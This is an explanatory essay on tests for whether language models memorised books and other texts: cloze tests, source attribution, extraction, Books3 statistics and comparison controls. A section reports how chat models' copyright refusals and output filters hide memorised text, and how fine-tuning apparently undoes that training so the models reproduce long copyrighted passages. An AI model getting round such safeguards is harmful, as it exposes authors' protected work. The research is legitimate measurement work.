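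To check whether Claude names Piper by default, a test would need to give it many comparable essays by other people and count how often it named Piper. None of the informal tests did this. A habit of naming famous people should have produced many confident mistakes in the controlled study, but there were few. When Fable gave a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, and 0.3% of all answers were wrong but given with at least 80% confidence. These figures are averages over many authors, so a model could still default to one name for a particular community.

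A model's explanation of how it identified an author does not establish how it did so. Claude's explanation to Piper was that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed, a claim she doubts. Desai and colleagues found that nearly all the checkable claims in the models' explanations were true. But a true claim about a reviewer's research interests may still have played no part in how the model identified that reviewer.

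### An author or a particular work

Claude's success with unpublished drafts and private reviews shows that naming an author is weak evidence that a model has seen the text, especially if the author has published a lot. The person named may not have written the text at all. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users, given only a username and a forum, and then asked it who had written the resulting text. Of the 166 users who were very familiar to the model and whom it had identified from real comments, it attributed its own imitation to the real user in 74 cases.

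Naming a particular work looks like better evidence. Srivastava and colleagues found that models gave the right title and author for the 2024 novels 0.1% of the time. But as with the name cloze, a low score on new books is weak evidence about famous ones, because the models could hardly have known the new titles. One of the books was a collection by Stephen King, and a model that recognised his style but named him with one of his older books would have scored zero.

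A model can guess the title of a famous older book by recognising the author's style. If a passage sounds like Harper Lee, *To Kill a Mockingbird* is the obvious guess, but guessing the right Stephen King novel from style alone is much harder. A correct title is therefore most informative when the book is little known or is one of many similar books by the same author.

### How much is a correct answer worth?

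The value of a correct answer depends on how often the model would have given it without having seen the passage. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(correct | seen) / P(correct | unseen).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model names the source of 90% of the passages in its training data and 2% of comparable passages outside it. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, so a correct answer is 45 times as likely for a passage the model has seen as for one it hasn't. Now suppose that the model can also name the source of 60% of the unseen passages, because it recognises the characters or the style. The ratio falls to 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. The model's score on seen passages is the same in both cases, but in the second, a correct answer is only weak evidence that the passage was in the training data.

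The odds before the test matter as well:

| Chance that the passage was seen, before the test | After a correct answer, ratio 45 | After a correct answer, ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 60% |
| 10% | 83% | 14% |

An older experiment on a related task shows the same effect with real data. In *AIDBench*, Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) asked models whether two *Guardian* articles had the same author. To stop the models from relying on topic, they paired articles by the same author on different topics, and articles by different authors on the same topic. GPT-4 Turbo's "same author" answers were right 90% of the time when three-quarters of the pairs shared an author, but 46% of the time when a quarter did.

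Precision fell mostly because there were fewer matching pairs to find. The model had become only slightly worse at the task. It recognised about half of the matching pairs in both cases, and its figures imply that it wrongly matched 16% of the other pairs in the first case and 22% in the second, so the likelihood ratio fell from about 3 to 2.5.

OWL allows a rough estimate of how much more often a model names the source of a passage if it was trained on that passage. GPT-4o named the source of 92.3% of the English passages, which were very probably in its training data, and 69.4% of the new translations, which could not have been. The ratio is about 1.3, and it would probably be even lower if the unseen versions had been in English, because GPT-4o performs better in English. With the names masked, the averages across all models were 33.6% and 6.7%, a ratio of 5, but some of that difference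 is again due to the unfamiliar languages.

Even a high likelihood ratio would only be evidence that the passage was in the training data. Evidence that the model memorised it needs a separate ratio. Suppose a model correctly names the source of 95% of the passages it could reproduce word for word, and 85% of those it was trained on but could not reproduce. A correct answer then favours memorisation over training without memorisation by only 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.1 to 1.

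## Does a high score show that the whole work was in the training data?

Even if a model fills in a missing name because it remembers the sentence, rather than because it recognised the book and guessed, it may have learned the sentence from a review, a study guide or a page of famous quotations. The developer may never have trained the model on the book itself.

The size of the score gives some idea of how likely it is that quotations alone explain it. If all of a model's correct answers come from memory, its training data must have contained roughly the same share of the test passages as the model got right. Quotations that cover a tenth of a novel could explain a score of 10%, but not the 76% that GPT-4 got on the first *Harry Potter* novel. But few books score nearly that high, and some correct answers may be guesses, so quotations covering only a few per cent of a book could often explain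 its score.

Publishers themselves put a lot of text online. O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher, lets anyone read chapters one and four of each book and the first 1,500 characters of each remaining chapter. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss tested GPT-4o on 24 of these books, and the free previews made up 18% of the paragraphs.

### Popularity raises both

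Chang and colleagues pointed out that a popular book is more likely both to be quoted and to be in collections of complete books. Books whose full text was in the training data will therefore tend to have high scores, even if the model learned everything it remembers of them from excerpts.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a developer trained a model on the full text of 80 out of 100 famous books and 20 out of 100 obscure ones. Suppose also that scores depend only on quotations, so that every famous book scores 20% and every obscure one 2%. The books in the training data would average 16.4% and the others 5.6%, a gap of nearly 11 points, even though training on the full texts had no effect on the scores.

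The correlation that Chang and colleagues found between scores and web copies is consistent with both explanations. In *Memorization*, Ma et al. (2025) found that they could extract more text from popular books, which they attribute to duplication in the training data. The duplicates could be complete copies or excerpts, so this result is also consistent with both explanations.

### A model partway through training

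Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence of excerpts in OLMo 7B, whose developers released its training corpus, Dolma, and more than 500 checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). They ran the name cloze on 14 evenly spaced checkpoints, using the same four books as in their ten-token test.

OLMo's scores on the two public-domain novels, *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Mysteries of Udolpho*, rose noticeably towards the end of training, between steps 450,000 and 557,000. Its scores on the two copyrighted books, *The Silmarillion* and *The Chosen*, did not jump in this way. OLMo got a name right in *The Silmarillion* as early as step 50,000, and its scores on both books then fluctuated slightly, with a few more correct answers later.

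Zhang and colleagues suggest that OLMo was trained on the full text of the public-domain novels late in training, because literary texts come last in the Dolma corpus. They think it learned the copyrighted books from quotations scattered throughout the data. They acknowledge that they could not match checkpoints to parts of Dolma.

These curves are based on very few correct answers. Each book has 100 passages, so each correct name adds one percentage point. OLMo averaged 0.76% on the novels from before 1923, which is less than one correct name per book. Its early success on *The Silmarillion* was a single name, which it could have guessed.

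The explanation for the late rise is also doubtful. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (*OLMo*, 2024) joined all the training documents end to end, cut them into pieces of 2,048 tokens and shuffled the pieces. A novel of 150,000 tokens would make about 73 pieces, scattered throughout training. The position of the novels in Dolma therefore does not show when OLMo was trained on them.

The late rise does coincide with the point at which OLMo began training on parts of the novels again. OLMo's training set was a sample of 2 trillion tokens from Dolma, and according to Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 7B*, the model reached 2 trillion tokens at step 452,000. It then began a second pass through the same data, in a new order, and got through roughly 23% of it. Groeneveld and colleagues expected so little repetition to have a negligible effect, but they were considering the model's general performance,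 not its memorisation of particular books. They also improved the model by reducing the learning rate to zero over a final 1,000 steps, which Zhang and colleagues' last checkpoint probably includes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that excerpts can produce some memorisation even without the full text, and that a high score therefore cannot prove that a developer trained on the whole book. They are right about what a high score cannot prove, but this experiment does little to support it. Dolma's only dedicated source of books is Project Gutenberg, so its developers are unlikely to have included *The Silmarillion* deliberately. But more than 80% of Dolma consists of web pages, one of which could contain a pirated copy, and Zhang and colleagues do not report searching for one.

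### Comparing books by year of publication

Jia and Nagaraj tried to measure how much the full text matters. Of their 12,916 books, 6,349 were in Books3. Ideally, they would have trained a model on a random half of the books, but training a model of commercial size would cost far too much.

Instead, they looked for something that affected which books got into Books3 but had no other connection with the scores. Economists call this an instrumental variable. Shawn Presser, who compiled Books3, took its contents from a pirate library called Bibliotik, which seems to have been much more active in some years than in others. Almost 14% of Books3 comes from just two years, 2013 and 2014. A book's year of publication is therefore strongly related to its chance of being in the collection.

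Suppose, for example, that 60% of the books from 2013 are in Books3, but only 20% of those from 2022, and that a model averages 12% on the 2013 books and 11% on the 2022 books. If the years differ in no other way that affects scores, the 40-point difference in inclusion must have caused the 1-point difference in scores. Being in Books3 would then raise a book's score by 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 percentage points. The calculation never compares books in Books3 with other books from the same year, so it doesn't matter if the pirates preferred popular titles.

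Jia and Nagaraj apply the same idea to all the years at once. For each year *t*, they calculate

Share<sub>*t*</sub> = books in Books3 first published in year *t* / all books in Books3.

The first regression used this share to predict whether a book was in Books3. Each percentage point of share raised the chance by about 7.7 percentage points, so a book from a year with a 7% share was about 46 percentage points more likely to be included than one from a year with a 1% share. The second regression estimated how much scores rose with the predicted chance of inclusion.

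The paper's headline figures are increases of 21–23% for the GPT models and 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama, relative to each model's average score. The effects are much smaller in percentage points. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Model | Average score | Effect of Books3, in percentage points | Relative increase |
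|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 (2.0 to 3.7) | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 (1.5 to 3.1) | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 (0.3 to 2.3) | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 (0.1 to 2.1) | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 (0.1 to 2.0) | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.4) | None detected |

GPT-4o thus gave about two more correct names out of 100 for books in Books3 than for books outside it. These figures come from a version of the study dated February 2025. The National Bureau of Economic Research later issued the study as a working paper with the same sample, and Sag gives the same percentages when discussing a version from May 2025.

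The true ranges are probably wider. The standard errors treat the books as independent, but all books from the same year have the same value of the instrument. The comparison is therefore between years, and there are far fewer years than books.

### Does the year matter only through Books3?

The analysis assumes that the year affects scores only through Books3, which economists call the exclusion restriction. Jia and Nagaraj say they see no reason why the year should matter in any other way after accounting for popularity and quality. When they added controls for each book's Goodreads reviews and ratings, the effects hardly changed.

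But the year could matter in other ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended too early to include the newest books. The year could also affect results for models with later data, because people had had much longer to review and quote a book from 2013 than one from 2022. The mix of genres may also differ between years, and the controls do not include genre, which affects how easy the missing names are to guess.

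One of Jia and Nagaraj's robustness checks can be used to test the assumption. It compares books from 2011–2020 with all the others, whether or not they are in Books3. Suppose that inclusion in Books3 raises a book's score by *e* points, and that the probability of inclusion is higher by *d* for books from 2011–2020. If the publication year affects scores only through inclusion in Books3, the gap in scores between the two groups should be *e* × *d*. Since *d* cannot be more than 1, the gap cannot be larger than *e*.

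The gap was larger than the estimated effect of Books3 for all six models. The difference was small for the GPT models, with a gap of 3.1 points against an estimated effect of 2.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2.9 against 2.3 for GPT-4o. It was large for the others. Gemini scored 3.3 points higher on books from 2011–2020, three times the estimated effect. The smaller Llama scored 1.1 points higher, although Books3 had no detectable effect on it.

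These results could still fit the assumption if inclusion raised scores much more for books from some years than for books from others. It seems more likely that books from the 2010s also score higher for some other reason. Because Books3 contains so many books from that decade, the estimated effects would then probably be too large.

The results for the most popular books also suggest a problem, because being in Books3 appeared to lower the scores of books with more than 1,000 reviews. Jia and Nagaraj call this puzzling and suggest that having the full text might hurt performance on the name cloze, but it is hard to see why it would. A more likely explanation is that the popular books from years with a low share include many older classics, which score well because people have been copying and quoting them for decades.

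The comparison can also underestimate how much having the full text matters. Jia and Nagaraj got the text of all their test books, including those not in Books3, from LibGen, another pirate library. A developer who trained on LibGen would have had the full text of both groups, so the measured effect of Books3 would be small even if having the full text mattered a great deal. This could be one reason why Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama had higher average scores than the GPT models but smaller measured effects of Books3.

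The study provides reasonable evidence that full texts raised the GPT models' scores. The effect was largest for little-known books, which have few excerpts online to take the place of the full text. If passages from the years best represented in Books3 had simply been easier to guess, the smaller Llama should also have scored higher on them, but it did not. The size of the effect is still very uncertain.

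### Thousands of books and one book

Even if the estimates were exactly right, they would be of very little use for judging an individual book. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across the sample, nearly five times the estimated effect of being in Books3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a book in Books3 would outscore an otherwise similar book outside it only about 56% of the time.

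Jia and Nagaraj could detect an average gain of two names per 100 because sampling errors largely cancel out over thousands of books. For a single book with a true score of 11%, sampling error alone is about 3 points, which is larger than that gain. An author whose novel scores 13% therefore cannot tell whether two of the correct answers are due to Books3.

Copyright cases usually need evidence about specific works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* criticises plaintiffs for citing research that reports only average rates of memorisation. It instead tests a book from beginning to end, which also helps to distinguish excerpts from the full text.

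The researchers took a window of 100 tokens at the start of a book and calculated the probability that a model, given the first half, would produce the second half exactly. They then moved the window forward by 10 characters and repeated the process, which gives about 27,000 overlapping windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give each of the 50 tokens in the second half a probability of about 87% on average. The results map where the memorised passages are in the book.

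If a model had learned a book from quotations, the map should show isolated patches around the famous lines. Most of the 14 models had memorised little of most of the 200 books in the study. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel almost entirely. The researchers could use the model to generate a nearly perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* novel from the first few words of its first chapter.

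Scattered quotations would hardly explain a model reproducing almost all of a novel, because together they would have to cover almost every sentence and the model would have to join them in the right order. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment in which models were trained on overlapping fragments of short texts, padded with random tokens. With fragments of 25 tokens, the models mostly failed to reproduce the texts, and even with 100 tokens only some succeeded. Real quotations come with more helpful context than random tokens, but a novel is hundreds of times longer than these texts.

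Recovering nearly all of a book is therefore strong evidence that its full text was in the training data. It does not show where the developer got the text, which could have come from Books3, another collection or an ordinary web page.

### Passages that people rarely quote

A tester without access to a model's probabilities can still compare different parts of a book, for example by running the cloze test separately on the most and least quoted passages. To estimate how often a passage is quoted, the tester can count the web pages that contain a ten-word string from it. If the training data contained only quotations from the book, the model's score on the rarely quoted passages should fall to the base rate. If the model still recovers many of the missing words, the training data probably contained much more of the text.

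The missing words need to be about equally hard to guess in both groups. People may tend to quote scenes with the main characters, whose names are the easiest to guess, and this would make the often-quoted passages easier. A low score on the rarely quoted passages is weak evidence that the full text was absent from the training data, because a model trained on the whole book once and on its famous lines a thousand times might memorise only the famous lines.

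Rosenblat and colleagues made a similar comparison between the free previews of O'Reilly books and the paywalled text. They had GPT-4o distinguish original paragraphs from paraphrases, as Janicki and colleagues did, rather than complete a cloze test. Their AUCs measure how well its results separated books published before its training cutoff from books published later.

If GPT-4o had learned these books from the previews, the AUC should have been higher for the previews than for the paywalled text. It was lower, at 0.64 compared with 0.82. But the previews consist largely of chapter introductions, so the two kinds of text differ in style. When the researchers compared the last free paragraph of each chapter with the first paywalled one, the AUCs were 0.80 and 0.74 respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant.

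So there is no sign that GPT-4o recognised the previews better, which is some evidence against the previews being its only source for the books. But the evidence is thin. Only five of the 24 books came out after the training data ended, and drafts of two of those had been available earlier on O'Reilly's platform. One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, is also the publisher's chief executive. All the books were in LibGen, which could have supplied the full text, but Rosenblat and colleagues note that excerpts might also have come from users' queries or quotations elsewhere online.

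### Searching the training data

With an open corpus such as Dolma, a tester can search for the book directly. Finding strings from every chapter in a single document would show that the corpus contains the whole book, while finding strings from only a few well-known scenes, spread over many documents, would suggest that it contains excerpts. Chang and colleagues did a simple check of this kind when they searched BookCorpus and found *Fifty Shades of Grey*.

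A search for exact matches can miss the source of a memorised passage. Liu and colleagues showed this by training models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on about 34 billion tokens of web text. They collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete exactly from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

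Liu and colleagues traced a random sample of these sequences and found near-copies of every one in the training data. When they also deleted text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the new models completed only about 1% of the sequences, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Someone searching training data for a novel should therefore allow for different editions, scanning errors and changes in punctuation, and search for short strings as well as long ones.

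## Does a low score show that the text was not memorised?

Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of the novel at a time, and nearly 80% when given 800. The weights were the same in both tests, so the first result greatly understated how much of the novel the model had memorised.

A model can score low on source attribution or a cloze test even if it has memorised the text. It may need a longer cue or be bad at the task. It may also refuse to quote, or a filter may block the right text after the model generates it.

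### How much of a book can a model reproduce?

The *Beloved* figures come from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, which tested 200 books from beginning to end on 14 models. The researchers picked 100 at random from Books3. They chose the other 100 themselves, including popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. But the share varies widely between books and between models. The table shows how much of each book lies in passages that the model would reproduce exactly at least 1% or at least 50% of the time, given the preceding 50 tokens. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

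| Model | First *Harry Potter* novel, at least 1% | First *Harry Potter* novel, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels. Pythia's score of 0.4% on *Harry Potter* would therefore be very poor evidence of whether the book was in its training data. The score may well reflect how much of the book Pythia memorised, since small models usually retain much less than large ones. Many low scores correctly indicate that a model memorised little of a text.

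A low score for one model is also weak evidence about another model of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

The researchers tested whether longer prompts make any text easier to guess, memorised or not. They used prompts of up to 800 tokens from *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a 2025 novel that could not have been in Llama's training data. Llama reproduced only the copyright notice, whatever the length of the prompt. The extra text it produced from *Beloved* with longer prompts was therefore very probably memorised. Cloze tests may also miss memorised text, because Chang and colleagues' passages were only 40 to 60 tokens long, about the length of the prompts that failed to reveal most of *Beloved*.

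The number of attempts also matters. In the *Great Gatsby* example from the first section, Llama 1 13B ended a passage with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. Fitzgerald's exact wording had a probability of 14.3%, and the version with the ellipsis had 14.8%. A tester who always takes the most probable continuation will therefore never see the exact wording, while one who samples repeatedly will see it about one time in seven.

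Other passages are far harder to extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues estimate that 100,000 attempts per passage would recover 12.3% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* word for word from Llama 3.1 70B. They conclude that the model has memorised much more of the book, 68.5%, because it assigns those passages a higher probability than any passage in a recent Brown novel that was not in its training data. At the lowest probability they count as memorised, a tester would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts to see the passage once.

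The 68.5% figure is less reliable than the 12.3% figure. Llama's training data probably included a great deal about *The Da Vinci Code* and nothing about the newer novel, and information about the plot and characters could raise the probability of some passages. Also, if memorisation means that someone could recover the text, it is debatable whether wording that nobody could ever sample counts as memorised.

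### Filling gaps and continuing sentences

Most language models learn to continue text, not to fill gaps in it, so a model might be able to continue a memorised sentence from its opening words and still fail to fill in a word missing from the middle.

Srivastava and colleagues suspect that this is why GPT-4o was so much better at naming the source of a passage than at filling in a missing name. They didn't test this explanation, and a simpler one is that a single clue can be enough to identify a famous novel. A fairer check would be to give the model the passage only up to the missing name and see whether it continues with that name.

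Unfamiliarity with the task cannot fully explain low scores. When Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on name cloze items, its score hardly rose. In Srivastava and colleagues' name cloze, few of the wrong answers came from misunderstanding the question. About 93% of them were names of the wrong character, and only about 6% were pronouns, titles, blanks or repetitions of the mask. However, across all the tasks, about 16% of the Qwen models' outputs were a jumble of languages, and these outputs are not evidence of what the models do or don't remember.

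### Refusals and blocked answers

Companies train their chat models to decline requests for long copyrighted passages, and some also filter the output. A test on such a system therefore measures the effects of this training and any filtering, as well as what the model has memorised.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. Their score is the share of the book that a model reproduced in long, nearly exact blocks and in the right order. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, the score was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1.

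GPT-4.1's score of 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter. The model refused to continue at the end of that chapter, and the score counts every later page as missing, whether or not the model had memorised it. The researchers recovered more text from GPT-4.1 in further runs, so the refusal had evidently kept some memorised text out of the score, and 4.0% is a minimum for what the model had memorised. Copyright alone does not explain the refusal, because the model also stopped during *Frankenstein*, which was published in 1818.

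A wrong continuation is more informative than a refusal. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote its own version of the opening scene, with the same characters and much the same events in different words. A model that paraphrases a text when asked to continue it probably hasn't memorised the wording, though a different prompt might still elicit it.

Ahmed and colleagues do not rank the four models because they used different settings for each. Their results varied widely by book. Claude reproduced at least 94% of four books, but most experiments recovered 10% or less. None of the models could continue even the opening of a novel from July 2025, which they could not have seen.

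Filters can also lower a score. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice that it had stopped to avoid reciting copyrighted material. A tester who marks this as wrong may be counting evidence of memorisation as evidence against it, because such a filter presumably stops text that matches a known work.

### The dispute over fine-tuning

If a chat model's training makes it reluctant to quote, further training might reverse the effect. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026) that it does. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose in an author's style. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

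Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never matched more than 26 consecutive words of a book, but afterwards its longest match was over 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels could reproduce passages by dozens of other authors, which they could not have learned from Murakami.

The study's best-known claim is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. This figure is the share of a book's words that fall within matches of at least five consecutive words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues discarded any run of five words that also appeared in the prompt.

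In September, Cooper (2026) published a detailed critique, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper, who co-authored the three extraction studies described above, accepts that the long matches are genuine and that fine-tuning could plausibly reveal a great deal of hidden memorisation, but objects to the coverage figures.

A five-word match is too short to be good evidence of memorisation, because a capable model will often produce five words of a novel by chance. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words of English. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer-generated stories instead of real books, its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest match stayed at 18 words.

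The prompts are another problem, because the summaries were about half as long as the passages, kept the events in order and often contained exact phrases from the book. Removing shared runs of five words does not remove the individual words. In Cooper's made-up example, the summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam, who decide to go down to the marsh. The model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the imaginary book, but it could have assembled them from the summary.

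Cooper also points out that the researchers did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. Doing so would have shown how much coverage a model can reach without any memory of the text.

The paper does contain some replies to these objections, at least in one version. Cooper writes that it does not report how long the matches were, but that version has a breakdown. When the models had trained on Murakami and the test books were by other authors, average coverage was 48.5%. About 77% of the covered words were in matches of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. Multiplying the averages gives a rough idea of how much of a typical book the models reproduced at length:

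0.485 × 0.056 ≈ 0.027,

or about 2.7%. Counting every match of at least 20 words raises this to about 5.7%. With a minimum of 37 words, the figure would be somewhere in between, far below 48.5%.

The researchers also scored books against text that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books, and average coverage was 11.1%. This shows how often common phrases match by chance, but it does not measure leakage, because the summaries for an unrelated book cannot leak the right names and events. In a second check, they found almost no correlation between how much a summary overlapped with its passage and the longest match the model produced. That supports the long matches, which Cooper does not dispute, but it does not test the short ones that make up most of the coverage.

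For some books, the long matches are strong evidence of memorisation on their own. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in matches of at least 50 words, which a summary probably could not have supplied. The study therefore shows that models can memorise a great deal of text that ordinary use does not reveal, but its coverage figures greatly overstate how much of a typical book the models reproduced in long passages.

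The clearest evidence that chat training hides memorised text comes from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both before and after that training. Before chat training, coverage reached 92%, and the longest match was 2,680 words. After chat training, coverage of the English test books fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The percentages have the weaknesses already described, but no summary could have supplied 2,680 consecutive words.

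The study also shows how a test can miss memorised text even when the model does not refuse. About 40% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one in the prompt. A tester who compares each answer only with the expected passage would count these matches as failures.

### Comparing the tests

The tests require a model to do different things, so they produce different errors. A tester with access to the model's probabilities doesn't need it to generate any text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) takes this approach furthest, looking for any trace of a sentence in the model's loss, which is its average surprisal over the sentence. Such a trace can be evidence that the sentence was in the training data even when nobody could recover its wording.

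| Test | What the model has to do | Access needed | Why it misses memorised text | Why it flags unmemorised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source attribution | Name the work or author | Answers | The model knows the wording but not where it comes from, or won't guess | A name, plot or style gives the source away |
| Name cloze | Supply one name | Answers | The cue is short, and gap-filling is unfamiliar | The model guesses a likely character |
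| Cloze with surprising words | Supply one unlikely word | Answers, plus a reference model to choose the words | As for the name cloze | The model knows the subject |
| Prefix probing | Continue for about 50 tokens | Answers | The cue is short, the model refuses, or a small difference spoils the match | The ending is a stock phrase or a simple pattern |
| Extraction of a whole book | Reproduce long stretches in order | Answers to many queries | The model refuses, a filter steps in, or the text drifts off course | Very rarely, if the matches are long and the prompts don't supply the text |
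| Probability of the original wording | Nothing | Word probabilities | The cue is short, or the threshold is too high | The text is predictable, or the threshold is too low |

Ideally, a study would run source attribution, a cloze test and extraction on the same passages and count how often the results agree. Srivastava and colleagues come closest, with all three kinds of task on the same 20 novels, although their prefix probing measured only how similar the continuations were to the book. All three tasks ranked GPT-4o first and the largest Llama second, but more capable models would probably do better on every task even if they had memorised no more. The main results are averages for each task, so they do not show whether a model could continue the same passages whose source it could identify.

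Other comparisons are mixed. Zhang and colleagues got broadly similar results from a name cloze and a ten-token test, but they compared them on only four books. Ravichander and colleagues identified more of the famous passages with masked names than with prefix probing for GPT-4, but fewer for GPT-3.5.

*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in story worlds, combined five tests to screen out stories that its six models might already know. It tested whether each model could recognise the work from its first 300 words, fill in a name, continue a passage, predict the ending and recognise the title. The study checked every positive result by hand and judged all of them to be false alarms, caused by easily guessed names, repeated scene headings and technical faults.

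Five negative results are better evidence than one, particularly with six models. But they do not show how well the tests agree on text that a model has memorised, because the researchers found no memorised text. The tests can also miss memorised text for the same reason. The passages in the name cloze and the continuation test were only 50 to 60 words long, so a model that needs 800 tokens of a story before it can recall the next line could fail both.

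## Which controls make a score interpretable?

To interpret a score, a tester needs to know what the model would have scored if it had never trained on the text. Testers can't observe that score for a commercial model, so they have to estimate it. Each control rules out some explanations for a high score but not others.

### Unseen texts for comparison

The obvious control is to run the same test on text the model has not seen. If the model fills in as many names there as in the suspect book, memorisation is not needed to explain its score on the book. Testers mostly use one of three kinds of comparison text.

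| Comparison text | Explanations it helps to remove | Explanations it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A new book by the same author, published after the training data ended | General English, the author's style and, within a series, recurring characters | Knowledge of the suspect book's own plot; changes in subject and vocabulary over time |
| An unpublished manuscript | General English | Recognition of the suspect book; differences in style, genre and quality |
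| An obscure book from the same period and genre | Period language and genre conventions | Recognition of the suspect book; the model may have trained on the obscure book too |

A tester also needs the suspect book's own base rate, because none of these texts shows how well a model can guess the names in a famous novel it recognises.

A book's text may also be available before its publication date. Rosenblat and colleagues counted *Building Green Software* as unseen because O'Reilly published it in March 2024, five months after GPT-4o's training data ended. They later found that draft chapters had been on O'Reilly's platform since July 2023. This kind of mistake usually makes the base rate too high, so the tester is more likely to miss memorisation than to report it wrongly.

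### Telling old text from new without a model

A comparison between seen and unseen text is fair only if the two sets are otherwise alike, and they rarely are. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data, contains Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 and after 2023, so a reader could sort most of them into seen and unseen by looking for a date.

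*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested simple programs that never query a language model on eight datasets used to evaluate membership inference. On WikiMIA, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the other articles, a program that only looked for dates identified 52% of the "seen" articles, and a classifier that looked at which words an article contains identified 95%. The best published method, which did use a language model, identified 43%. The simple programs beat the best published result on all eight datasets, though on some the margin was tiny.

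Novels have the same problem even though they contain few dates. BookMIA consists of excerpts from books that GPT-3 had apparently memorised and from books first published in 2023 or later. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on word counts alone and got an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.88 for the best test that used GPT-3 itself. Some of the most useful clues were trivial, such as the word "upon" and the way the files split contractions like "didn't". Das and colleagues got 0.91 with a similar classifier. It still scored 0.80 when no author appeared in both the training and test data, so it was not just learning characters' names.

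Matching publication dates does not necessarily solve this. Meeus and colleagues examined two groups of Project Gutenberg books that had similar original publication dates, between 1850 and 1910, but were put online at different times. The classifier separated the groups almost perfectly, partly because the site's standard notices had changed. After the researchers cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89. The more recently digitised books contained fewer old spellings, such as "mediæval", and fewer racial slurs.

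Despite these results, the published tests may have been detecting memory rather than dates and spellings, but their scores cannot establish this when a word count does better. Cloze tests have the same problem when the older items are easier even without memorisation, as they may have been with the scientific papers from 2020.

Assigning texts at random to the training and held-out sets removes the bias. Developers of some open models set aside a random part of their data before training, and Meeus and colleagues' classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on these splits, close to chance. Many of the held-out texts still share passages with the training data, because web text is full of copies. Deleting the overlapping texts brings the bias back. After one strict round of deletion, the classifier's AUC on scientific papers rose from 0.50 to 0.73.

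Testers of commercial models have no random split, but before testing they can check whether a classifier based on word counts can tell their two sets apart. If it can, a difference in scores is ambiguous. If it can't, the sets may still differ in subtler ways, so testers can also give the items to a reference model trained on neither set to see whether one set is easier.

### Choosing the original from paraphrases

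A model that recognises a book can use what it knows about the plot to fill a gap. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a test in which knowing the plot should not help. The model has to pick the original passage from a set that also includes three paraphrases. All four versions contain the same events and characters, so only the wording can distinguish them. Shuffling and translation change the wording, and show how much a model can do without the original wording.

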